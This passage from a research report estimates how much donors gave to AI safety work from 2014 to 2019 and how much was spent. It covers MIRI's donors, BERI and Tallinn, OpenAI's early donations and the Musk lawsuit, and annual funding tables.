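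The apparent fall from 2015 to 2016 is mostly due to timing. MIRI ran two campaigns in 2015 but only one in 2016, which ended in October. The 2016 campaign fell about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target, but donations in November and December made up the shortfall. MIRI received about $430,000 in December 2016, more than in either of the previous two Decembers, when it had been running campaigns. Together, the autumn campaign and the December donations raised $1.03 million, slightly more than the $960,159 from the two 2015 campaigns.

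The fall in donations after 2017 came almost entirely from cryptocurrency. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), cryptocurrency holders supplied about 6% of the 2018 campaign, whereas 66% of the 2017 campaign arrived in cryptocurrency. Other donations to the campaign totaled about $0.85 million in 2017 and $0.89 million in 2018.

Cryptocurrency donations to MIRI fell to about $1.17 million over the whole of 2018, a less steep drop than in the campaign. If the Canadian investor gave Ether, that one gift made up 87% of the year's total. MIRI therefore received substantial cryptocurrency gifts in two consecutive years, but each year's total depended on one to four donors.

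Matching funds became more important in 2018, when they supplied about 37% of the campaign, or roughly $350,000. The poker players' new challenge matched $229,000 of donations to MIRI. Employers added more than $62,000. On Giving Tuesday, Facebook and PayPal matched $40,072 before their $7 million fund for all charities ran out within 16 seconds.

In a small experiment with Ether, the company WeTrust used a different kind of match. It divided its matching fund among 18 charities by a formula that heavily weighted the number of donors, so many small gifts could attract more matching money than one large gift of the same total value. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, while the charity in second place received 22. MIRI won over 91% of the matching fund, but the whole campaign brought it only a little more than $31,000.

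The 2019 campaign fell well short of its $1 million target. MIRI suggested several reasons, including low Ether prices, the tax changes and its decision to keep much of its research private, which made its work harder for donors to judge. Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs so they could donate had also moved into charitable work. MIRI did not know how much each factor had mattered.

MIRI's 2019 campaign raised $350,000 less than its 2018 campaign, and the loss of matching money explains this drop better than ether's price does. MIRI took part in one outside matching event in 2019, compared with three in 2018. The poker players' 2018 challenge had brought in $229,000, about two-thirds of the drop. Ether's price can help explain why the 2019 campaign raised less than the 2017 one, but ether was worth about $130 at the end of both 2018 and 2019, and cryptocurrency was already a minor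 part of the 2018 campaign.

How much MIRI raised also depended partly on chance. MIRI noted that one to four large donors strongly affected each campaign, and that many of them gave only once or irregularly. In 2019 it received no gift above $100,000 and only two above $50,000.

The surge in donations in 2017 continued to pay for MIRI's work after the boom ended. MIRI had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million. It used the extra money mainly to recruit researchers, through workshops for computer scientists and about $170,000 for nine interns. It also spent about $300,000 on securing and renovating a larger office.

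The far larger cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and FLI came in 2021, so they don't belong in a total for the period before 2020, although they came from two people who had also given in 2017. The anonymous donor of May 2017 gave MIRI a different cryptocurrency, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159. Together the two gifts were about eight times MIRI's cryptocurrency income for 2017. Buterin also made a very large gift to FLI in Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency.

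MIRI (2024) explained that after the large donations of 2020 and 2021, it did not need another formal fundraiser for several years. Donors connected with cryptocurrency had given MIRI substantial support in boom years, according to a footnote in its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. This pattern began between 2015 and 2019, and MIRI came to expect it.

### Other named donors

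Comparing the lifetime totals on MIRI's November 2021 list with dated gifts helps to show what belongs to 2015–2019.

| Donor | Total by November 2021 | Dated gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $763,970 in 2017; $4,378,159 in 2021 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | No full record |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $526,316 in 2013; $104,822 in 2014 |
| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | None |
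| Christian Calderon | $367,574 | $367,575 in 2017 |
| Blake Borgeson | $350,492 | $300,000 in 2016 |
| Marius van Voorden | $71,461 | $59,251 in 2017 |

McCaleb gave 82% of his total in 2013 and 2014, so he gave at most about $142,000 from 2015 onwards. Almost all of the money from Calderon, Borgeson and van Voorden came from one large gift each, made in 2016 or 2017. Nearly all of Merritt's $750,000 could have come either before 2015 or from 2015 onwards.

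About $269,000 of Buterin's total has no date. MIRI said in 2021 that he had given more than $1 million before that year's gift, so he probably made other donations between 2017 and 2020. Some of the amount could also be matching money.

Borgeson's $300,000 was 13% of MIRI's income in 2016. Borgeson, a computational biologist, had co-founded the drug discovery company Recursion Pharmaceuticals. He later joined MIRI's board and helped it recruit. Large donors had also held positions at the institute before 2015.

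Lists of named donors leave out some of the largest gifts. Besides the two anonymous Ethereum investors, an unnamed donor gave MIRI $219,000 in 2015, 14% of that year's total, just as Peter Thiel stopped his support. The donor made no later gifts under the same description.

Poker players were a distinct group of donors. In late 2015 a player known as Ferruell offered to match up to $50,000 in donations, according to MIRI (2015). MIRI credited Raising for Effective Giving and a related foundation with at least $137,023 that year, and Raising for Effective Giving alone with $93,548 in 2016. With the players' matching money from 2017 and 2018 and $115,000 from the gambling company PokerStars, the total over four years is about $870,000. Not all of that came from poker, because the foundation also passed on money from other donors. Even so, a small fundraising charity could direct almost as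 much to MIRI as a major individual donor.

### Tallinn's money and the regranting funds

Tallinn's largest known gift of the period went to BERI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that he gave about $5 million for BERI's grants programme in December 2017. This was nearly as much as MIRI raised in total that year, and more than four times what Tallinn had given MIRI directly by November 2021.

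Andrew Critch, who had been a researcher at MIRI, created BERI to support research groups, and Tallinn's gift also made it a significant regranter. BERI ran a grants programme for individuals whose projects needed less supervision than contract work, and made larger grants to organisations.

BERI gave MIRI $200,000 in 2017, including $100,000 during the December fundraiser. It also gave $100,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. By November 2021, BERI's grants to MIRI had reached $1,101,000, so $901,000 came after 2017. If all of that $901,000 came from Tallinn's $5 million gift, it made up 18% of the gift.

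Tallinn's $5 million all falls in 2017 if it is counted when he gave it to BERI, but mostly in later years if it is counted when BERI granted it. Counting BERI's grants also leaves out Tallinn's name, because MIRI lists them under BERI.

If gifts are attributed to their original donors, individuals gave about as much in 2017 as Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety outside OpenAI. MIRI received about $4.4 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy and BERI. BERI received $5 million from Tallinn and two gifts of $100,000 each, one anonymous and one from the Casey and Family Foundation. These total $9.6 million, compared with Open Philanthropy's $9.4 million. Open Philanthropy's figure includes money for later years, so individuals probably paid out more in 2017. However, BERI's remit also covered other threats to human survival, and some of its money may have gone to them.

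In 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over much of BERI's role as a regranter. Its first money came from BERI, and so originally from Tallinn, which means his 2017 gift already includes the fund's early grants. The fund later became a major supporter of MIRI, with $3,372,000 on MIRI's April 2026 list. It is not on the November 2021 list, so its first rounds in 2019 probably gave MIRI little or nothing.

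Smaller donors could give through the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, a website where donors pool their money and specialists choose the recipients. EA Funds' *March 2017* records a single grant of $14,838 to BERI, less than a third of the $50,000 that Critch had requested. The grant helped BERI get started nine months before Tallinn's gift.

The fund's support for AI safety was much larger in 2018, when it recommended two grants to MIRI totaling $529,000, about a tenth of MIRI's income. Including the BERI grant, the fund's AI safety grants came to at least about $544,000 by the end of 2018, counting only these two recipients. MIRI had received $678,994 from the fund by November 2021, so the fund gave it at most about $150,000 in 2019.

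## Do the early donations to OpenAI and to university AI ethics centres count?

OpenAI's nonprofit received about $133 million in donations, more than Open Philanthropy's listed AI commitments from 2015 to 2019. OpenAI probably spent only a few percent of the donations on safety research. Universities received tens of millions more for work on AI ethics, mostly on problems outside the narrow scope. Including or excluding this money changes a total far more than omitting any small grant.

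Three things help decide whether a donation counts: what the donor said the money was for, what the recipient did with it, and how much of it went to safety research. The new donors that OpenAI (2018) welcomed in February 2018 included Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who had both supported MIRI.

### The $1 billion announcement

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion. Tax filings show that the nonprofit received $133.2 million, about 13% of that sum, from its founding through 2021, according to *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in* (2023). Only $3,066 of the $133.2 million arrived in 2021, and OpenAI (2025) gave the same total for 2016 to 2020 in an October 2025 court motion.

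The founders chose the $1 billion figure partly for effect. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Elon Musk replied in an email that they needed a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI (2024) published the email after Musk first sued it. The nonprofit ended up raising a third more than the founders had privately planned.

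In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had pledged the $1 billion himself. The email supports a weaker claim, that he promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. They gave about $95 million, leaving about $905 million, of which Musk gave about $38 million.

The $1 billion is not a commitment as this report uses the term, because donors had not awarded grants adding up to that amount. The founders had named YC Research, a nonprofit linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, as a donor, but it never gave OpenAI anything.

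A small part of the $133.2 million arrived after 2019. Musk paid OpenAI's office rent until September 2020, and about $2.5 million of his money probably came in that last year. At most about $131 million had therefore arrived by the end of 2019.

### Who gave the $133 million?

Much of what we know about OpenAI's donors comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the federal lawsuit Musk filed in August 2024 accusing OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarised his payments in a pretrial order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Musk gave approximately $38 million, of which $12.7 million paid for office space. The rest came in instalments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017.

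Those instalments total about $25 million, or five payments over eight quarters. Musk suspended them in 2017, while the founders were arguing about who would control OpenAI. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, then gave enough to cover salaries and operations. Musk kept paying the rent after he left the board in February 2018.

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and counts Open Philanthropy's grant at its full value.

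| Donor | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 38.0 | 29% |
| Open Philanthropy | 30.0 | 23% |
| Gabe Newell | 20.0 | 15% |
| Sam Altman | 3.8 | 3% |
| Reid Hoffman and all others | 41.4 | 31% |
| Total | 133.2 | 100% |

Newell, the co-founder of the video game company Valve, gave OpenAI $20,008,279 in 2018, according to an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*. This was about 40% of what OpenAI raised that year. Altman testified that OpenAI had wanted $100 million that year but raised just under $50 million.

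The figure for Altman is less certain. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*, a second-hand account of the tax filings, describes it as a loan he later forgave. It also reports that Hoffman's foundation gave $1 million in 2016 to a Y Combinator charity, which probably passed it on to OpenAI. Hoffman's total contribution must be larger, since he also covered the gap in 2017 and increased his giving in 2018.

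Other major donors included Amazon Web Services, the trading firm Alameda Research and Fidelity Charitable, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Amazon and Alameda were companies, so a count limited to private people and foundations would exclude their gifts. Musk gave through a donor-advised fund at Fidelity Charitable, so listing both as donors could count some of his money twice.

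OpenAI argued in the case that Musk had made no cash donations to it, because of the route his money took. He first gave to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption). Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. In each case the intermediary legally owned the money before OpenAI did.

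Gonzalez Rogers did not accept that giving through intermediaries cut Musk's connection with the gifts. Musk had advised them to give the money to OpenAI, and nobody had identified a case in which they didn't. Her ruling concerned his right to sue, but the same reasoning supports crediting him as the original donor of the $38 million.

### What did Musk say the money was for?

OpenAI's founders wanted to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", adding that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to The Verge's *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial* (2026). The founders also wanted someone other than Google to develop the technology. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation gave its purpose as funding the research, development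 and distribution of AI technology. The court's summary does not mention a separate programme of safety research.

Musk told the court that he had donated to OpenAI on the conditions that it remain a nonprofit and make its work open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. Neither condition required OpenAI to spend anything on safety.

The legal question was whether Musk gave the money for a specific purpose, which is close to the question that matters for a funding total. Under the trust law that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a charitable trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. For example, money given to a research hospital to support medical research would count as a gift for a specific purpose, even though the hospital already does such research. She found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached his two conditions,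 so she let the case go to trial.

At the trial in April and May 2026, Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donations. He said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and charter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on his gifts, and none did, including Musk's financial adviser and his chief of staff, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Reece's blog (2026). OpenAI had also reported no restricted donations of this kind in its tax filings or audited accounts.

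On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late and stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so it never decided what the money was for, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

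The verdict therefore does not settle how to classify Musk's $38 million, but the evidence suggests it was general support. Musk and OpenAI's other founders worried about the dangers of AI, but he left OpenAI free to spend most of the money on building AI, and the rest went towards its rent.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was also general support, but it was meant to reduce AI risk. Newell had no comparable record of funding work on AI risk. OpenAI was then training a team of AI agents to play Dota 2, a complicated game made by his company. IlSoftware.it's *Gabe Newell sostenne OpenAI con 20 milioni* describes the project as a test of large-scale reinforcement learning. It was research into AI capabilities, and only indirectly into safety.

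### How much paid for safety research?

The cost of OpenAI's safety team gives a rough idea of how much of the donations to OpenAI to count as safety funding. Farquhar estimated that the team cost about $450,000 in 2016 and expected the same in 2017, enough for one and a half people at his rate of $300,000 per researcher. Donations to OpenAI averaged about $33 million a year from 2016 to 2019, so the team would have cost about 1.4% of an average year's donations.

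The share must have risen as the safety team grew, though OpenAI did not publish separate accounts for the team. If OpenAI had five safety researchers in 2018 and ten in 2019, they would have cost $4.5 million over those two years. Adding $900,000 for 2016 and 2017 gives $5.4 million, or 4% of the donations. If computing doubled the cost of each researcher, the share would be 8%.

For the share to be as high as 10% at the original rate, OpenAI would have had to employ an average of about 20 safety researchers in 2018 and 2019. A share of half would have required more than 100.

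Donations may not have paid for the whole team in 2019. In March OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to which it then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the subsidiary. Because Microsoft invested in return for a share of the profits, its money doesn't belong in a philanthropic total, even if some of it paid for safety research.

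An estimate based on staff time also leaves out any influence that donors had on the organisation. Open Philanthropy's lowest guess for the governance share of its own grant was 35%. Most donors had no representative on the board to argue for safety, so applying that share to all the donations, which would give $46 million, would be a mistake.

The table shows the main choices for donations to the end of 2019.

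| What counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| All donations to OpenAI's nonprofit | About $131m |
| Gifts from Musk and Open Philanthropy, because both were concerned about AI's dangers | About $65m |
| Open Philanthropy's grant only, because its purpose was to reduce AI risk | $30m |
| The estimated cost of safety research | About $5m |
| Nothing, because OpenAI mainly built AI | $0 |

Counting all the early donations to OpenAI and university AI ethics centres would add about five times the total of Open Philanthropy's listed grants to recipients other than OpenAI and CSET. If a combined total already includes Open Philanthropy's grants, the other donations to OpenAI add about $101 million.

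### University centres and ethics funds

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge University is the closest of the ethics centres to AI safety. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust committed £10 million (about $15 million at the time) to it over ten years. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, helped lead the Leverhulme Centre, which brought together philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists to study the near-term and long-term effects of AI.

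Farquhar estimated that the centre spent $50,000 on value alignment and related policy work in 2016 and $500,000 in 2017. The grant averaged £1 million a year, or about $1.3 million at 2017 exchange rates, so the 2017 figure was almost 40% of an average year's funding. If spending stayed at that level, the total for 2016 to 2019 was about $1.6 million.

Berkeley was one of the centre's partner universities. The Leverhulme Trust's $1.5 million for Stuart Russell's group there was probably part of the £10 million, so listing both amounts would count some money twice.

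The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund was larger but less closely related to AI safety. It began in 2017 as a $27 million collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Hoffman gave $10 million and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018). Other backers supplied the remaining $16 million.

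The fund's stated aim was to develop ethical AI that would serve the public good. This could include preventing a catastrophe, but it also covers general AI ethics. Farquhar left the fund out of his totals, and in a narrow count it is safest to do the same, except for any grants that dealt with severe harm.

In November 2016, the law firm K&L Gates gave Carnegie Mellon University $10 million to endow work on the ethics of AI and other computing technologies. An endowment pays for work mainly from investment returns, so very little of the gift itself reached researchers before 2020. Farquhar, who had few details, estimated the programme's 2017 spending at $500,000, which is what a 5% annual draw on the endowment would provide. The gift also came from a company, not a person or foundation.

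| Recipient | Full gift | Narrow estimate to the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | About $15m | About $1.6m |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27m | None identified |
| Carnegie Mellon | $10m | $0–1.5m |
| Total | About $52m | About $1.6–3.1m |

The upper estimate for Carnegie Mellon assumes that it spent $500,000 a year from 2017 to 2019 and that all the work was relevant, which is unlikely. Even with this estimate, a narrow count would include no more than about 6% of the money.

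### The $583 million count

A still wider count would include all gifts for AI. In October 2018 the Chronicle of Philanthropy added up the gifts publicly announced since 2015 and found $583.5 million from nine wealthy donors. The table groups the 11 gifts by stated purpose.

| Purpose | Gifts | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, teaching or applying AI | 6 | $555.0m | 95% |
| Ethics and effects of AI | 4 | $18.5m | 3% |
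| Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute | 1 | $10.0m | 2% |

The financier Stephen Schwarzman gave $350 million of this to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a new college of computing. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave another $125 million to his own institute for research on giving AI systems common sense. Other gifts paid for courses at an engineering school and for AI in heart medicine. MIT's college was also meant to study the ethical use of AI, so the second row would be larger if we could separate that part of the gift.

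The list omits much of the relevant money, including Musk's $38 million and Newell's $20 million for OpenAI and all of Open Philanthropy's grants. The Chronicle counted gifts that wealthy individuals had announced, so it missed money given through a grantmaker and gifts whose amounts donors had not publicised. Subtracting the unrelated gifts from $583.5 million would therefore not produce a total for AI safety.

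### Should a total be wide or narrow?

A wide count can include useful work that donors did not label as safety. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Developers later used this method to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. Safety researchers led the project, but they relied on reinforcement learning methods from general AI research, so counting only their salaries leaves out part of the work behind the result.

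Donations can also have value long after the recipient spends them. Brockman testified that the OpenAI nonprofit's stake in the company was worth over $150 billion in 2026, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. That is more than 1,000 times what donors gave. The nonprofit could spend some of it on safety work.

But later usefulness is a poor test for money given before 2020. Almost any advance in AI might eventually help safety researchers, including Allen's research on common sense, so this test could add most of the $583.5 million to the total. Donors would also get credit for results they did not foresee. The same research at OpenAI made AI systems more capable, which could increase the danger as well as help reduce it.

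A narrow count shows how much people gave specifically to prevent severe harm, and how small that sum was compared with other giving for AI. But it depends on labels, so it can include projects relabelled as safety work and miss more useful ones that went by another name. It also makes Musk's gifts to OpenAI hard to classify, because fear of AI was one of his reasons for funding a laboratory to build it.

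Counting commitments and spending separately resolves part of this problem. The donor's purpose is the better test for commitments, because it shows what the donor decided to support. Open Philanthropy's $30 million therefore counts in full in 2017, but the ethics fund does not count. The recipient's work is the better test for spending, so OpenAI adds about $5 million over four years, whoever gave the money. Musk's $38 million is best shown separately, because even if it counts as a commitment to AI safety, nearly all of it paid for something else.

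## How much was given and spent each year?

Donors committed about $140 million to AI safety from 2014 to 2019, and $85 million of it went to OpenAI and CSET. Research groups spent much less in those years, probably between $37 million and $68 million. Annual commitments rose and fell sharply, while spending grew every year.

### Farquhar's estimates for 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar produced the first annual totals in an article for AI Impacts. He estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. His spreadsheet lists 45 programmes at 33 named organisations, although in the article he counts more than 50 organisations in 2016.

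Most of the entries are FLI grants, which Farquhar spread over several years on a fixed schedule. For example, he counted 37% of Stuart Russell's $342,727 award (about $127,000) in 2016 and 31% (about $106,000) in 2017, and left the rest, about $110,000, for later years.

He priced company teams at $300,000 per researcher, and counted only the relevant share of organisations that worked partly on AI safety.

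The table groups his 45 entries, in millions of dollars.

| Group | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| FHI, with the Strategic AI Research Centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Other FLI grantees | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| CHAI, ethics centres and others | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
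| Company teams | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.54 | 10.07 |
| Total without company teams | 1.75 | 2.58 | 4.94 | 7.97 |

The totals for 2014 and 2015 match the published ones exactly, and rounding explains the small difference in 2016. The 2017 entries add up to about $0.4 million less than the article's $10.5 million, and Farquhar does not explain the gap. Another of his tables gives $9.09 million for 2017 because it leaves out the Center for Applied Rationality.

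Removing the company teams leaves mostly gifts and academic grants. Farquhar wrote that total spending roughly doubled in 2015, but almost half of the increase came from companies. Without them, spending grew by 47%.

Company figures also depend heavily on the assumed cost of a researcher. The $1.60 million for 2016 covers just over five people at $300,000 each, so assuming $400,000 instead would add about $0.5 million. Farquhar listed OpenAI with the companies, but donations paid for its team, so its $450,000 a year in 2016 and 2017 belongs in a philanthropic total.

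### How reliable are the entries?

The 2017 forecast exaggerates growth because Farquhar counted the Center for Applied Rationality differently in each year. For 2016 he included only its FLI grant, worth about $40,000 that year. For 2017 he included $1 million, roughly its whole budget, although the centre taught reasoning skills and did no AI research. Without the centre, the total excluding companies grows by 42% from 2016 to 2017 instead of 61%.

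Several other entries have little evidence behind them. The figures for FHI's general programme came from a conversation. Farquhar marked two 2017 entries as guesses, the $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality and the $100,000 for a new group at Yale that studied the global politics of AI. These two entries and FHI's programme make up 30% of the 2017 total, excluding companies.

Farquhar's figure of $150,000 for OpenAI's safety team in 2015 is almost certainly wrong, because it would fund half a researcher for a full year and OpenAI started only that December.

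The spreadsheet also omits three of FLI's 2015 awards, which funded a project by Peter Asaro, a project by Heather Roff and a conference by Moshe Vardi. It has no entry for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had a budget of about $750,000 in 2017 and spent a little less than half of it on AI. It lists zero for FLI itself in 2015, although FLI held its Puerto Rico conference that January.

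Some money may appear twice, because MIRI's entry is its whole budget and Farquhar also listed its FLI grant separately, at about $90,000 in 2016 and $80,000 in 2017.

These errors are small compared with the totals for 2014 to 2016, and some cancel out. The 2017 figures are much less certain. Farquhar called them "a very loose guess" and had not asked the new centres how quickly they expected to grow. He also left out Yoshua Bengio's planned centre in Montreal, which received $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy later that year. However, his forecast of $2.0 million for MIRI was close to the roughly $2.1 million it spent.

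### Spending in 2018 and 2019

Farquhar's series stops at 2017, but many organisations later disclosed their budgets for an annual charity comparison on LessWrong. The comparison began in 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, and was meant to help small donors choose where to give. Its 2017 to 2019 editions list budgets for several of the main research groups.

The independent groups grew quickly from 2018 to 2019. MIRI's spending rose from $3.75 million to $6.0 million, which agrees with its tax return. Ought's rose from $500,000 to $1 million, and AI Impacts' from about $90,000 to about $316,000. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group led by Seth Baum, increased its spending from about $140,000 to $250,000, though it also studied nuclear war and other dangers.

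CHAI spent $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019, the most that Russell had thought it could spend in its first year.

FHI is the largest gap in the data. In 2017 it asked the reviewer to leave it out, and in the next two years it did not answer questions about donations. The 2018 review reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, an average of about $4.5 million a year. The reviewer thought the money was largely for AI safety, but Open Philanthropy's partial breakdown does not confirm this.

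The next table combines Farquhar's estimates, the reported budgets and the relevant grants, in millions of dollars. The low total leaves out groups whose spending on AI safety is especially uncertain, and the high total includes them. Neither total includes Google's teams, the Center for Applied Rationality or general ethics funds.

| Spending | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
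| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.10 | 3.75 | 6.00 |
| CHAI | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| Ought, AI Impacts and GCRI | – | – | – | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.57 |
| FLI awards | 0 | 0.13 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| Other university and student grants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.02 | 3.21 |
| Low total | 0.95 | 1.78 | 4.05 | 6.47 | 9.83 | 13.52 |
| FHI's other AI work | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
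| OpenAI's safety team | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Two Cambridge centres | – | – | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CSET | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.00 |
| High total | 1.75 | 2.58 | 5.25 | 9.07 | 16.75 | 32.94 |

A dash means no separate figure is available. The table spreads FLI's 2015 awards over the years using Farquhar's schedule and counts everything left after 2017 in 2018. The 2018 awards follow the same schedule shifted three years later, so 37% of the money falls in 2019. The "other university and student grants" are Open Philanthropy's and include its support for BERI. The table spreads them evenly over their terms.

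The high total uses the upper limits of several assumptions, counting all of FHI's $13.4 million as money for AI safety and assuming that CSET spent a full fifth of its $55 million in its first year. CSET started in January 2019 and had to hire almost everyone, so it probably spent much less. Without CSET, the high total for 2019 is $21.9 million. The OpenAI figures assume five safety researchers in 2018 and ten in 2019, at Farquhar's cost per researcher.

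Even the low total grew every year, from about $1 million in 2014 to $13.5 million in 2019. MIRI accounted for 40% of the increase. FLI's first round made the largest difference in 2016, but its money was running out by 2018. Farquhar had warned in AI Impacts of a possible "funding cliff" that year, as grants to FLI's researchers and FHI ended. Some projects may have lost funding, but the field did not shrink. MIRI's growth alone made up for the decline in spending from FLI's awards.

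### Commitments by original donor

The table below is in millions of dollars and counts each gift in full in the year it was awarded. It attributes all of Open Philanthropy's listed grants to Moskovitz and Tuna, although other donors contributed a small part of the money.

| Commitments | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 0 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 62.8 | 111.5 |
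| Musk, through FLI | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Tallinn, through BERI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Other donors to MIRI and BERI | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 14.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 49.0 | 5.7 | 64.2 | 140.5 |
| Total without OpenAI | 1.2 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 64.2 | 110.5 |
| Total without CSET | 1.2 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 49.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 85.5 |
| Total without either | 1.2 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 55.5 |

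The fourth row covers gifts from hundreds of people, including Buterin, the anonymous cryptocurrency donors and Tallinn, for his direct gifts to MIRI. It excludes grants from Open Philanthropy, FLI and BERI because the first three rows already include that money. It includes the $0.5 million that MIRI received from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2018 because the fund's money came from other donors.

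The 2019 figure in that row, about $1.4 million, is an estimate. It is the $4.55 million of contributions listed on MIRI's tax return, minus about $2.6 million for an even share of Open Philanthropy's two current grants and the $600,000 that BERI gave MIRI between December 2018 and November 2019.

The table excludes most donations to OpenAI because the donors did not give them specifically for safety. It also excludes donations to FHI, most of which have no public dates. The FHI omission matters most in 2014, when FHI did almost half of the field's work.

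### The same grants spread over their terms

A second version of the table divides each grant evenly over the years it was meant to cover. CHAI's five-year grant of $5.56 million, for example, becomes $1.11 million a year from 2016 to 2020. This gives a better idea of how much money was available for each year's work, though it does not measure spending.

We made assumptions about how to divide some grants between years. Four of Open Philanthropy's grants have no recorded length, so we spread them over three years, as we do both FLI rounds and Tallinn's gift to BERI. Ought's first grant could last from one to three years, so we spread it over two. We start counting MIRI's October 2017 grant and Tallinn's December 2017 gift in 2018. We count individual donations with no stated term in the year MIRI or BERI received them.

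| Grants spread evenly | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 59.0 |
| Musk, through FLI | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Tallinn, through BERI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Other donors to MIRI and BERI | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 14.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 32.4 | 83.2 |
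| Total without OpenAI and CSET | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 42.2 |

Rounding explains small differences between the totals and their parts. Musk's row includes only the $7.5 million in FLI's award lists, of which the last $0.7 million fell in 2020.

The assumption that Tallinn's gift was spread over three years implies grants of about $1.7 million a year, which is close to the $1.6 million BERI awarded in the year to November 2019. The four Open Philanthropy grants of unknown length total only $3.8 million, so assuming longer terms for them would not change the overall pattern.

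Over the six years, commitments exceed the evenly spread total by $57 million. CSET's grant for 2020 to 2023 makes up $44 million of the difference. Most of the rest is money for other groups to use after 2019, plus the $2.5 million of Musk's pledge that no award list accounts for.

### Why commitments jump and spending does not

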